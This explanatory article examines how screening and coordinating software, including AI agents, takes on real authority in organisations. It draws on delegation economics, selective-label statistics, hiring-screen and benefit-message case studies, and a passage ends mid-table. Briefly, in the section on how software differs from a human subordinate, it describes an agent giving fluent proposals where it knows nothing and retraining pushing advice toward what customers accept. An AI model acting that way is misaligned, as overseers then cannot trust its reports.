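# Software that coordinates work and controls access to decisions in organisations

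## What does an organisation hand over when software screens and coordinates its work?

Companies and public bodies use software to sort incoming cases, prepare decisions for officials or managers to sign, and assign work to employees and other programs. The right to decide, known as formal authority, usually stays with people who hold it through an office, a contract or a law. But those people work from what the software shows them, so effective control over the outcome, which economists call real authority, can end up elsewhere. Organisational researchers have debated similar arrangements involving secretaries and junior staff since the 1940s. The question now covers more kinds of work because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read and write ordinary text and so take over clerical judgement that earlier programs could not.

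An invented city permit office has six permit officers and four inspectors. It receives about 400 applications a week, for garden decks, shop signs, loft conversions and the occasional block of flats. The city has installed a software agent, a program that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions such as sending messages or changing records. The agent reads each application, sorts it into a queue, drafts a recommendation and books an inspector. An officer still signs every permit and every refusal, so the office's formal powers have not changed.

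Suppose a café owner applies to put a roof over her terrace. She attaches a photo of the drainage plan to her covering email, so the agent doesn't find the plan on the form. It marks the file incomplete and, before any officer has considered the application, moves it to a queue that the officers open when they have time. This is attention control, which means determining which cases, messages or facts reach a person, in what order and when.

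Or suppose the file reaches an officer the same morning. The agent's draft gives her two choices: refuse, or approve on condition that the owner installs a sprinkler system costing more than the roof. The draft leaves out a third option, the building code's exemption for open-sided structures. This is an example of option framing, which covers the choices a person sees and how the software describes them, ranks them or sets one as the default.

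In a third version, the officer approves the roof subject to inspection, but the agent books the visit for seven weeks later because it groups visits by district to save driving. The café owner therefore has no terrace for the summer, despite the officer's approval. Scheduling the visit is an example of coordination, which means dividing work, assigning it, passing information between those who do it and resolving conflicts between their tasks. Coordination is a large part of what managers do, and the payments company Block set out to give it to software when it reorganised.

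The application stalls in all three versions, but the office would record a refusal only in the second, if at all. Gatekeeping, which means determining who or what passes to the next stage of a process, can work through attention control, option framing or coordination. A rough test can tell these easily confused mechanisms apart. It was attention control if the officer would have acted differently had she seen a file that never reached her. It was option framing if she saw the whole file but would have decided differently given another list of choices. It was coordination if her decision would have been the same but the result still depended on who did what and when.

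To delegate is to give someone else a task along with some discretion over how to do it, and the principal is the person or body they then act for. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Agency* (2017), describes the usual institutional form, in which one party's act counts as another's under the right conditions. When lawyers file the papers, for example, the company has filed for bankruptcy. The officer's signature works this way, so when she refuses, the city has refused. The agent's sorting fits less well. The city has given the agent discretion over sorting, but nobody treats the agent's use of that discretion as an act of the city. Nobody at the city would say that it had turned the café owner down by leaving her in the slow queue, though she might say so.

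### Rules, scores and agents

How much discretion an organisation hands over with a task depends on the software. The oldest kind applies fixed rules. An office can use it only for instructions that someone can write as exact conditions, such as "if the building would cover more than 40% of the plot, send the file to zoning", but anyone who can read the rule can predict the result for every applicant. Errors occur when the programmer makes a mistake or the rule's author failed to foresee a case.

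A statistical score comes from a model fitted to past cases. The permit office might supply ten years of applications and get back, for each new one, an estimated chance that an inspector will find a violation. The office chooses the data, the thing to predict and the cut-off, but it cannot give the model written instructions, such as to be lenient with streets that flooded last winter. An unchanged model normally gives the same application the same score each time, and the office can measure how often the scores are wrong over a thousand files. It may be hard to explain why a particular file scored 0.71, and the scores will reflect whatever inspectors tended to look for in those ten years.

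An agent built on a language model takes instructions in plain English, such as "Put the flooded streets first, and don't hold people up over paperwork if the information is somewhere in the file." Such an agent might well find the photographed drainage plan. It might also read "somewhere in the file" more broadly than the head of the office meant, or treat two similar applications differently because the applicants worded them differently. Its behaviour can change when the vendor that supplies the model introduces a new version. *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, a blog essay that compares people, code and agents, distinguishes them by how they are controlled. Specifications, tests and permissions govern ordinary code, while prompts, access to tools, memory and approval loops govern an agent. An agent's typical failures are misinterpretation and drift, whereas code has bugs.

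Systems in use often combine all of these. The permit agent would probably use a rule-based checker for plot coverage and a scoring tool for inspection risk, then write the summary itself. Staff can therefore believe that their office runs on rules when most of the discretion lies in how the agent writes the summary.

### Gatekeepers, premises and attention

The psychologist Kurt Lewin developed the idea of the gatekeeper in wartime research on what families in a Midwestern town ate. He published it in papers between 1943 and 1947, reprinted in *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951). Lewin observed that food reaches the table through channels such as the shop and the garden, and that each channel has gates where somebody lets food in or keeps it out. In the families his colleagues interviewed, that person was nearly always the wife, although her husband's tastes and the children's refusals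 influenced what she bought.

Lewin noticed that forces can change direction at a gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a piece of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price is her reason for making sure that someone eats it. He saw this too in universities that are strict about admission and then do everything to help weak students through. A permit file may well become harder to turn down in the same way once the agent has labelled it "ready for approval".

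Lewin also wrote that gates are governed "either by impartial rules or by" gatekeepers, and that where there is a gatekeeper, anyone who wants change must first find out who it really is. Fixed-rule software falls under impartial rules. An agent built on a language model is harder to classify. It has no relatives to favour, but the office cannot learn what it lets through by reading a rule, so someone has to study its behaviour, much as Lewin proposed to study the housewife's.

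Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a more general account in the same decade. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) argues that people reach decisions from premises about values and facts, and that organisations steer their members largely by supplying those premises. A major, for example, does not fire the machine gun, but he decides where the gunner stands and what the objective is. Simon also asks whether an executive's next contract will reach the executive at all, and what preparatory work others will have done by then. His definition of authority allows it to run upwards. An executive who accepts his secretary's recommendation on filing cabinets without examining its merits has accepted her authority. By the same definition, an officer who signs the agent's draft without reading it has accepted the agent's authority.

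In one of Simon's examples, the head of a recreation department may never consciously weigh children's health against the prevention of delinquency, yet the programme he runs gives each some weight in practice. The permit agent's bookings likewise determine how much the café owner's summer counts relative to inspectors' driving time. Quite possibly nobody at the city chose that weighting or knows that it exists.

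Simon's reason for filtering the premises of decisions, given in a 1971 essay, was that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes in context. He argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, in a passage that Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) reproduces, and he suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the cost of reading it. He concluded that an information system saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", a test that *Information and Attention* cites. Three decades later, in *Organizing and coordinating talk and silence in organizations*, Simon (2002) still held that the task of organisational design was to be severely selective in passing on information.

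By Simon's test, a filter is useful because of what it withholds. An agent that forwarded all 400 files with a summary added to each would only have given the officers more to read. The permit agent is therefore not at fault simply for keeping things from people, but officers can check what it withheld only by using the attention they were trying to save.

### Governing by proxy

Dorval's essay *Governing the agent means governing the organization by proxy* (February 2026) applies this line of thought to software agents. It argues that an agent inside a workflow becomes a filter whose small choices harden into norms, so whoever governs the agent governs the organisation. Dorval names five zones where this happens, and each has a counterpart in the permit office. Perimeter is what falls inside or outside a service, such as whether a roofed terrace counts as building work. Hierarchy is what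 ranks as primary and what can be ignored, such as putting the fire report above the neighbour's letter. A norm is a "standard recommendation" with no explicit rule behind it, which is how sprinklers might become the usual condition for terraces. Silence is how the agent handles gaps, such as whether it leaves a missing roof height blank or infers it from a photograph. Decision is which cases the agent escalates to a human.

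Hierarchy and decision fall mostly under attention control, and norm falls under option framing. Silence is harder to classify, because filling a gap by inference changes the facts themselves before anyone sees them. Dorval says a lot about how an agent shapes a judgement but very little about coordination, or how the agent assigns work.

"Proxy governance" is a convenient label for indirect rule over an organisation, intended or not, through the software that filters, frames and coordinates its work. It is not an established term. Dorval writes "by proxy" but never "proxy governance", which also has an unrelated meaning: the rules and practice of shareholder voting, where investors appoint a proxy to vote for them at company meetings.

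Dorval offers an argument but no data. Evidence is most needed for the accumulation of small choices, which the essay calls "decision debt". It seems right that a clerk's slip may stay in one file while an agent's can recur in every similar file. But a repeated error is also easier to spot than forty scattered ones, and an office can correct all the later files by correcting the instruction. Whether decision debt grows probably depends on whether anyone is looking for it.

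### What delegation offers, and how many organisations have taken it up

The permit office bought its agent for two ordinary reasons, speed and consistency. With 400 applications a week, each officer has a little over half an hour per file if she does nothing else, and she also has telephone calls, appeals and site meetings. The agent reads a file in seconds and works through the night. It can also bring the office closer to a single reading of the building code, which six officers may have read in six different ways. Consistency has some value even when the shared standard is mediocre. In Simon's example, ten people building a boat will do better if they all follow one mediocre design than if each follows a separate plan.

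Savings are less certain. In a survey of managers for the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 80% said AI had improved their own productivity and half said it helped them make better decisions. Only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and about a fifth said running costs had limited their use of it.

Official statistics give the soundest picture of how far delegation has gone, and they show that it is limited. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is the most relevant source because it counts decision-making systems separately. In the spring of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year. Of those, 13.7% used AI decision-making systems, which is about 2.6% of all businesses, up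 from 0.7% a year earlier. The published category does not separate systems that act alone from systems that prepare a decision for someone to approve.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey answered by about 117,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those approached. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace any. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that about 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, and only 10% of those called their use extensive. Neither set of figures separates agents from other kinds of AI.

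Other surveys report much higher figures, partly because they differ in whom they ask and how they count. In an April note, the Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with an estimate of 78% from another American survey, which weights firms by employment. The ONS adds that asking senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all produces higher figures than asking about direct use by workers or in particular functions.

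The available figures on agents come from consultancies, vendors and the trade press. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 48% of 1,667 senior executives said agents act across their workflows, but IBM had selected people who were responsible for AI. The consultancy EY reported in December 2026 that 41% of the organisations it surveyed let agents make or approve major business decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Canada's 2.6%, but the two surveys probably covered very different organisations and defined a decision differently.

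Some evidence points towards less delegation. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier, and such a large drop in one month probably reflects, in part, a change in who answered.

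PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that every wholesale firm in its survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restrict agents to look-up access, so the agents can only retrieve information. A firm with this restriction could truthfully say that it lets no software act, since its agent can't issue permits or move money. But the restriction barely limits attention control and option framing, because the agent still affects which files come up and what the summary contains.

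## How can software settle a decision it has no right to make?

If a firm lets its software agents only look up information, people formally keep the right to make every decision. Long before such agents existed, sociologists and economists explained how actual control can shift while formal rights stay the same. Their explanation starts with what a right to decide consists of.

### Office and command

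In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. Authority is narrower, and exists where a group of people will probably obey commands from a given source because they are formally obliged to, whatever they think of the content. In Weber's example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has influence over them, but it has authority only if it can give them orders and expect them to comply.

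In a modern organisation the right to command belongs to an office with a defined sphere of competence, and nobody owes its holder obedience outside that sphere. The holder typically gets the post on technical qualifications, draws a fixed salary, hopes for promotion and answers to a superior. Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, adds that rules strictly limit the means of coercion an official can use, and that private firms have the same hierarchy of offices as the state.

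The permit agent cannot order the officer to sign, and she breaks no duty if she ignores its draft. By Weber's definition the agent has no authority, even if she signs everything it produces. It does have authority by Simon's definition if she accepts the draft without examining its merits.

The disagreement is mostly about a word, because Weber knew the situation well. He described bureaucratic administration as control on the basis of knowledge, and he expected the trained permanent official to get his way in the long run against his nominal superior, the non-specialist Cabinet minister. Officials also gain power from the files and facts they collect through their work, which is one reason they like official secrecy.

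### How a subordinate gets real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a mathematical model on Weber's point about knowledge. A principal and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at the outset, and at least one would do so much harm that nobody would pick at random. The principal holds the formal right to choose.

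The principal and the subordinate both investigate the projects. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns this with probability e. If he does, he proposes the project he likes best, which may not be the best one for her. If her favourite is worth B to her, his is worth αB to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree.

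If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite and can do without his proposal. If only the subordinate has learned them, she accepts what he proposes, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice of her own would be worse than doing nothing. She could still overrule him, but she has no reason to, and so he has real authority. If neither has learned anything, he admits it and no project goes ahead. Before she subtracts the cost of her own investigation, the principal can therefore expect

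EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate's proposal decides the matter in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

Suppose an executive signs a company's supply contracts, and a software agent compares the suppliers and proposes one for each contract. She has time to investigate one contract in five, so E is 0.2. The agent's comparison is sound nine times out of ten, so e is 0.9. The software settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the contracts. The executive settles 20%, and the remaining 8% have no informed proposal. If the right supplier is worth 100 to her and the agent's proposal is worth 80, she can expect an average of 77.6 per contract, with 20 coming from the contracts she investigates and 57.6 from those she doesn't.

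| Contracts she investigates | Value of the agent's proposal | Software settles | She settles | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 72% | 20% | 77.6 |
| 50% | 80 | 45% | 50% | 86.0 |
| 20% | 95 | 72% | 20% | 88.4 |
| 50% | 95 | 45% | 50% | 92.75 |

Going from one contract in five to one in two raises her expected value by 8.4. The extra attention is worth at most that much, since it also takes up her time. If the agent's proposals improve to a value of 95, the same extra attention adds only 4.35.

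### Why review shrinks as the proposals improve

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates until the added burden of a little more effort equals its added benefit. This gives (1 − αe)B = g′(E), where g′(E) is the added burden. She investigates less when the subordinate's interests are closer to hers (a higher α) or when he is informed more often (a higher e), because either change lowers the left-hand side.

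In the supply example, the left-hand side is 28 when the proposals are worth 80 and 14.5 when they are worth 95. Suppose that investigating 20% of contracts was initially the right amount, and that the marginal cost of attention grows in proportion to the share she investigates. When the proposals improve, she should cut that share to about 10%. The software then settles 81% of the contracts, and her expected value rises from 77.6 to about 87. She gives up some control because the proposals are better, not because she has become lazy or gullible.

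A heavier workload has a similar effect, because time spent on one subordinate leaves less for the others. An executive who signs off the output of ten agents will check each one less closely than if she had only one.

Urgency also affects whether an executive should check a proposal before signing it. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where she can start checking only when the proposal arrives, and she loses a day of the project's returns for each day of delay. If the proposal is good enough, she signs without checking. Suppose a day's work gives her a 10% chance of finding the best supplier. Ignoring interest, their formula implies that she should sign proposals worth 80 at once if the contract's benefits run out within 40 days. For proposals worth 95, the limit is 190 days.

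The same equations give the value of her formal right to decide. If she gave the agent the final word and decided only when it had nothing to propose, her expected value would fall from 77.6 to 74, so the right is worth 3.6 to her. It is worth so little because it matters only when she and the agent have both reached an informed view (18% of contracts) and they disagree. In the simplest version of the model, where α is the chance that both prefer the same project, she overrules the agent on 3.6% of contracts, or about one in 28.

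Aghion and Tirole suggest counting such overrulings as one way to measure who really decides, with a correction for subordinates who don't propose what they expect to lose. A company also can't tell from the overruling rate alone whether it has a good agent or an executive who rarely investigates. An executive who investigates 20% of contracts and gets proposals worth 95 overrules 0.9% of them, and so does one who investigates 5% and gets proposals worth 80.

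### Where software differs from the model's subordinate

In the model, the subordinate's favourite project may bring him perks or a better career, but investigating takes effort. If the principal overrules him more often, he tries less hard because he is less likely to get the project he wants. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat too much to supervise, because an overloaded manager has to leave her staff alone, and staff who know this try harder.

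This argument fails for software. The agent compares suppliers just as thoroughly after the executive has rejected its last ten proposals, so checking every proposal takes only her time. A company that has overloaded its managers to encourage initiative among their subordinates gets no such benefit from overloading the people who supervise its agents.

People working alongside the software still adjust their effort according to who makes the decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) cites a model in which a firm may rationally withhold authority from an AI system that outperforms its staff, because the staff would stop putting effort into their own judgement once the system made the decisions. How often firms reason this way is unclear. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on people and technology at work and found that only 14 had direct evidence on how decision authority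 is allocated.

Software also lacks the subordinate's reason for admitting ignorance. In the model, a random project might hurt him as well, so he prefers to say he doesn't know. A bad contract doesn't hurt the agent, so it may produce a fluent proposal for the last tenth of the contracts too. If the executive can't tell such a guess from a sound proposal, the 8% of contracts that would have come back to her undecided go through on a guess. If each guess costs the company 50 on average, her expected value drops from 77.6 to 73.6.

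A more basic difference concerns α. With a human subordinate, the gap between a proposal worth 80 and the best choice, worth 100, reflects what he wants for himself. The software agent has no office, salary or career, yet the gap remains, so it must have another source.

### Whose aims fill the gap

Someone in purchasing may have told the agent to look for the lowest unit price, though the executive cares more about on-time delivery. The vendor may have built in a preference that its customers cannot change. The agent's priorities may also differ from the executive's without anyone intending it, if the underlying model learned from text that mentions large, well-known suppliers far more often than small ones.

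A company can partly find out what shapes the agent's proposals by changing its instructions and rerunning last year's contracts. If the proposals change in the intended direction, whoever can edit the instructions has a good deal of control over the outcome. If they barely change, the cause probably lies with the vendor or in the training, and the company's staff may have less influence than they think.

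Two works from 2026, a paper and a blog essay, locate power in how software is designed and configured. *The Authority Resolution Framework*, by the independent researcher Shariff (2026), draws on Weber to argue that agents shift power within organisations, rather than removing it, to whoever controls an agent's objective and the limits on what it may do. Shariff also points out that staff have always made up for the difference between an organisation's written rules and its practice. They know, for example, which managers' approval is a formality. An agent that works from the written rules does not have that information. The paper proposes a score for the distance between documented and practised authority, and an audit of who controls each agent's design, but Shariff has not yet tried either in an organisation.

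*When Execution Is No Longer Human* calls control over an agent's instructions, tools, memory, evaluation and escalation thresholds "architectural power". In its example, several departments of a drug company share an agent. The research leads want novelty, finance wants weak projects stopped early, and the compliance staff want stronger evidence before anything proceeds. Each asks the agent which compounds should advance, and the answer depends on whose priorities the settings reflect. Aghion and Tirole noticed that a subordinate with several bosses can sometimes play them off against one another. Here, whoever configures the agent can favour one department without the departments meeting to argue about it.

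Neither Shariff nor the essay offers data on how often this happens, but the arithmetic of the supply example supports them. If the executive still looks into only one contract in five but gets someone to improve the agent's instructions until its proposals are worth 95 instead of 80, her expected value rises by 10.8. Looking into half of the contracts would have raised it by 8.4. One good change to the settings can be worth more than a great deal of extra checking, and she needs to make it only once, but someone who makes a bad change can do harm on the same scale.

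Aghion and Tirole suggest identifying who holds real authority in an organisation by finding out who gets courted. Because a supplier can't court a software agent, it may instead court the analyst who decides whether delivery times count for a fifth or a tenth of the score.

The configurer gains only part of the control that the executive has lost. An analyst who writes "prefer reliable suppliers" has not foreseen how the agent will apply those words in 400 different contracts. The analyst also has a superior who can demand to see the instructions, though here again she has real control only if she knows enough to judge them. The instructions are easier to judge than the contracts, because there are far fewer settings than cases, but an instruction can look harmless until someone examines what it does.

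### The right to overrule and the off switch

The obvious objection is that a software agent can hardly be in control when the executive can reject any of its proposals, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. The economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) make the same point about people in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They argue that because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, formal authority resides only at the top, and subordinates have at most informally delegated authority.

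The formal right to decide is worth having even for someone who doesn't investigate. Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority becomes completely empty in their model only because the principal never loses by accepting an informed proposal. If some proposals would cost her money, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled those out. The executive could likewise insist that every proposal come with a current extract from the insolvency register, which she can check in a few seconds without knowing which supplier is best. This works only for facts that someone can verify, and most of what makes a supplier good can't be verified.

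Switching the agent off is a much cruder remedy. Without it, and with no more time than before, the executive would make a sound choice on one contract in five, and her expected value would fall from 77.6 to 20. She could recover part of the loss by working longer hours. But if the agent's proposals are only somewhat worse than they should be, she would lose far more value by switching it off than she loses through those proposals.

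Stopping a single decision costs less, but it still costs something once the agent has acted. Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for arrangements in which a subordinate may act without approval and the principal can stop him afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the loss is large enough to justify that cost. If cancelling a contract costs 25, the executive will knowingly keep a supplier who is 20 worse than the best one. A power to intervene therefore protects her against large losses but leaves the software to decide when the differences are small. Over several thousand contracts, the small losses may add up to more than the large ones.

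All of these powers also depend on knowing when to use them. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how an executive can lack that knowledge even when everyone has done competent work. An analyst might report that a supplier's price holds only if a port reopens by March. The agent's summary mentions the condition near the end, a manager's briefing for the executive leaves it out, and she approves the contract. Nobody has said anything false, but she never saw the fact that would have made her hesitate. Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds she needs and those she can access.

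Hill's paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, and Hill acknowledges that such gaps existed long before AI. The paper's most useful point is that explainable software does not close them. A system may explain its reasoning perfectly to the analyst, but the executive will still be uninformed if the explanation doesn't reach her intact. Conversely, she can responsibly rely on a system that nobody can explain, provided she has its test results and known limits in front of her when she signs.

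A related model by Deimen and Szalay suggests that the right to overrule is weaker still. In the model, one division of an organisation has made observations that another needs. The informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, the other takes the advice at face value, and the result is the same as if the informed division had held the formal right to decide. The permit agent's one-page summary is a report of this kind. An officer who reads every word of it has examined the agent's conclusions but not the application, so careful reading of the draft may not raise Aghion and Tirole's E.

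The executive needs a source of information other than the software to know when to overrule it. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) proposes a decision rule in which the organisation takes a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and one from an independently validated method, and changes the weights as evidence about the system comes in. If the system recommends ordering 1,000 parts, the established forecast is 600, and the system has a weight of a quarter, the company orders 700. Dixon separates the system's reported confidence in its answer from the evidence that it deserves trust, so the system does not gain weight by sounding more confident.

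In Dixon's simulations, this rule did better than five simpler ones across most conditions. But when the AI system was persistently poor, a simple rule that moved every recommendation towards the validated method did better. The tests used invented environments and a replay of past market data, so they are weak evidence of how a real purchasing department would behave. The rule also requires a second recommendation, and many companies buy an agent so that they can stop producing one.

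### When giving up control is the better choice

So far, limited attention has caused the loss of control. Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), studies a principal who might give up control on purpose. Her subordinate knows more than she does but wants something slightly different, and he cannot prove what he knows. She can take his advice and decide herself, or let him decide. Dessein finds that she should let him decide as long as their conflict of interest is small compared with her uncertainty.

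Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a manager who knows the figure always wants 10 more than that. If the executive lets him set the budget, it will be 10 too high every time. If she keeps the decision, she will discount whatever figure he gives her, he will inflate it to allow for the discount, and she will soon be unable to rely on exact figures. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right budget is below or above 30. She then sets the budget at 15 or 65, and her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 17.6, compared with 10 if she had let him decide.

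Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than giving up control entirely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, presents a model he considers reasonable in which delegation lacks this advantage. So the case for dropping the veto depends on details of the situation that an executive may find hard to establish.

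For software, the argument depends on whether the advice adapts to the person receiving it. In Dessein's model, the information degrades because the adviser anticipates the discount. If an agent overstates every budget by 10 whatever the executive does, she can work out the bias from past projects, subtract 10 and keep the decision, with better results than either arrangement with the manager would give her. But if the vendor regularly retrains the agent on which of its proposals customers accept, the agent may come to resemble the manager, because each round of retraining could cancel the discount she had just learned to apply.

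## What happens to the cases that software does not pass on?

An executive who knows that an agent overstates budgets can correct every budget she receives, but she can't correct for a case that never reaches her. Software usually keeps cases from people through a score with a cut-off, the order of a queue, a limit on how much of a file it reads, or a rule for when to call a person.

### Cut-offs and queues

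A cut-off turns a score into a yes or a no. The hiring-software vendor pymetrics had job applicants play up to 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already in that job from those of random people in its database. The software scored every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

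*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications that went through this process between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those further. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. A low rank matters less when there are fewer applications, so a score that is practically final at a large employer may only be advice at a small one. In earlier research cited in the paper, employers shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

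Cases that software does not prioritise wait longer, though they are not rejected. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 2 million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025), an official description of the system, software searches each message for words and phrases that suggest a risk of harm, scores it, and flags it in red if the score passes a threshold. Case managers use the flags to decide what to answer first. Staff used to add such flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

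In 2024 the software flagged 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. Case managers therefore open six or seven flagged messages for each urgent one, while about one urgent message in five waits with the unflagged messages. DWP still answers every message, so a missed flag delays the reply. The delay does little harm if staff clear the queue by evening, but it could be serious if they are a week behind.

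### Twenty applicants nobody misses

Suppose a company receives 1,000 job applications, of which 50 are strong. Its software passes 100 of the applications to a recruiter, and 30 of those are strong. The recruiter judges every file correctly and picks those 30. The other 20 strong applicants are among the 900 whose files she never receives, and she cannot tell from the 100 files she has that they exist.

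The software still helped. If the recruiter had read 100 random applications, she would have found about five strong ones. To find all 50, she would have had to read 1,000.

The effect of the missing 20 on the company depends on how many people it needs. If it has 25 vacancies, it fills them all with strong applicants and loses little, although 20 people have lost their chance. If it has 45, it ends up 15 short. Its managers may then conclude that good applicants are scarce and raise the salary or advertise more widely, even though enough good people had applied.

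*Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic friction" for the share of qualified candidates that a screening system rejects, which here is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A frequent cause is vocabulary. The software treats a skill as absent because the applicant used a different job title or phrase for it. But the company can't work out the 40%, because it doesn't know that there were 50 strong applicants to begin with. The recruiter would have received 100 files with 30 strong ones among them in each of these cases:

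| Strong applicants among the 900 | Strong applicants in total | Share of strong applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 90 | 120 | 75% |

If the company lowered the cut-off to let through another 100 files, it would learn about people who had just missed it, but not about someone who scored near zero because she described her experience in unusual words.

### Why the records can't show the error

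Suppose the company follows up everyone it hires and finds that nearly all of them do well. This confirms that the recruiter chose well from her 100 files, but the company learns nothing about the other 900 because people it never hired have no performance to record.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, and earlier decisions determine which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court that wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial can learn only from those whom judges released, because defendants in custody had no opportunity to miss trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for judging a new system come from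 the decision process it is supposed to improve.

A statistician would normally try to correct for this by giving more weight to the accepted cases that most resemble the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions under which exact estimates are possible. One is that, among people with the same recorded details, acceptance was unrelated to how they would have turned out. The other is that every kind of person had some chance of being accepted.

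Human gatekeepers tend to violate the first assumption, because a judge notices things in court that no database contains. Software with a fixed cut-off satisfies it, because it uses only the recorded details. But the software completely violates the second assumption, because an applicant who scores 0.3 has no chance of getting through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) had already warned in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything relevant.

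Consistency is one of the main reasons for buying such software, but it makes it harder for a company to learn whether it is rejecting good applicants. Six recruiters with different habits will now and then let through the kind of applicant that most of them reject, and the company can see how that person does in the job. A single program with a fixed cut-off never lets such applicants through unless the company deliberately passes on some low scorers at random.

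Retraining may hide the problem further. If the company updates its software with the results of recent hires, the software can get better at separating the 30 strong applicants from the 70 weak ones. Its measured accuracy then rises while the other 20 still get low scores.

DWP acknowledges a related weakness in its message system. The staff who supplied the training examples flagged only messages that contained particular key words, so urgent messages without those words may appear in the data as non-urgent. If DWP measured the 79.7% against similar flags, the true figure is probably lower.

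DWP has a second tool that scans about 25,000 letters a day and lists the senders who may be vulnerable. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), developers tested it before launch mostly on synthetic and publicly available documents, plus two real letters with the personal details removed. Staff then checked its output daily. Checking the flagged letters reveals false alarms, but someone has to read the other letters to find vulnerable senders the tool missed. DWP has kept its ordinary casework going alongside the tool, so staff can still find them that way, whereas the company with 900 unread applications has no other process for finding the ones its software missed.

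Some organisations know even less about their own filter. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, matches job seekers with employers by searching a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries from five years of this work. The agency kept no record of whom the searches had left out and did not systematically track what happened to the people it shortlisted. The vendor had not disclosed how the platform matches and ranks candidates.

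Galdón-Clavell found no people aged 55 and over in the agency's data, although they made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Comparing an agency's data with outside figures in this way can show that a group is missing, but not how many of its members would have suited the jobs.

Another employer may also hire one of the 20 and show that the first company was wrong, but this is less likely if both use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so it can't show how many of these people would have been good employees.

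### What a trial of AI interviewers found

A company can compare what two gates lose by assigning applicants to them at random. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did this with job interviews at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview by a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The AI and human interviewers used the same guide, and applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

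| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| were still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

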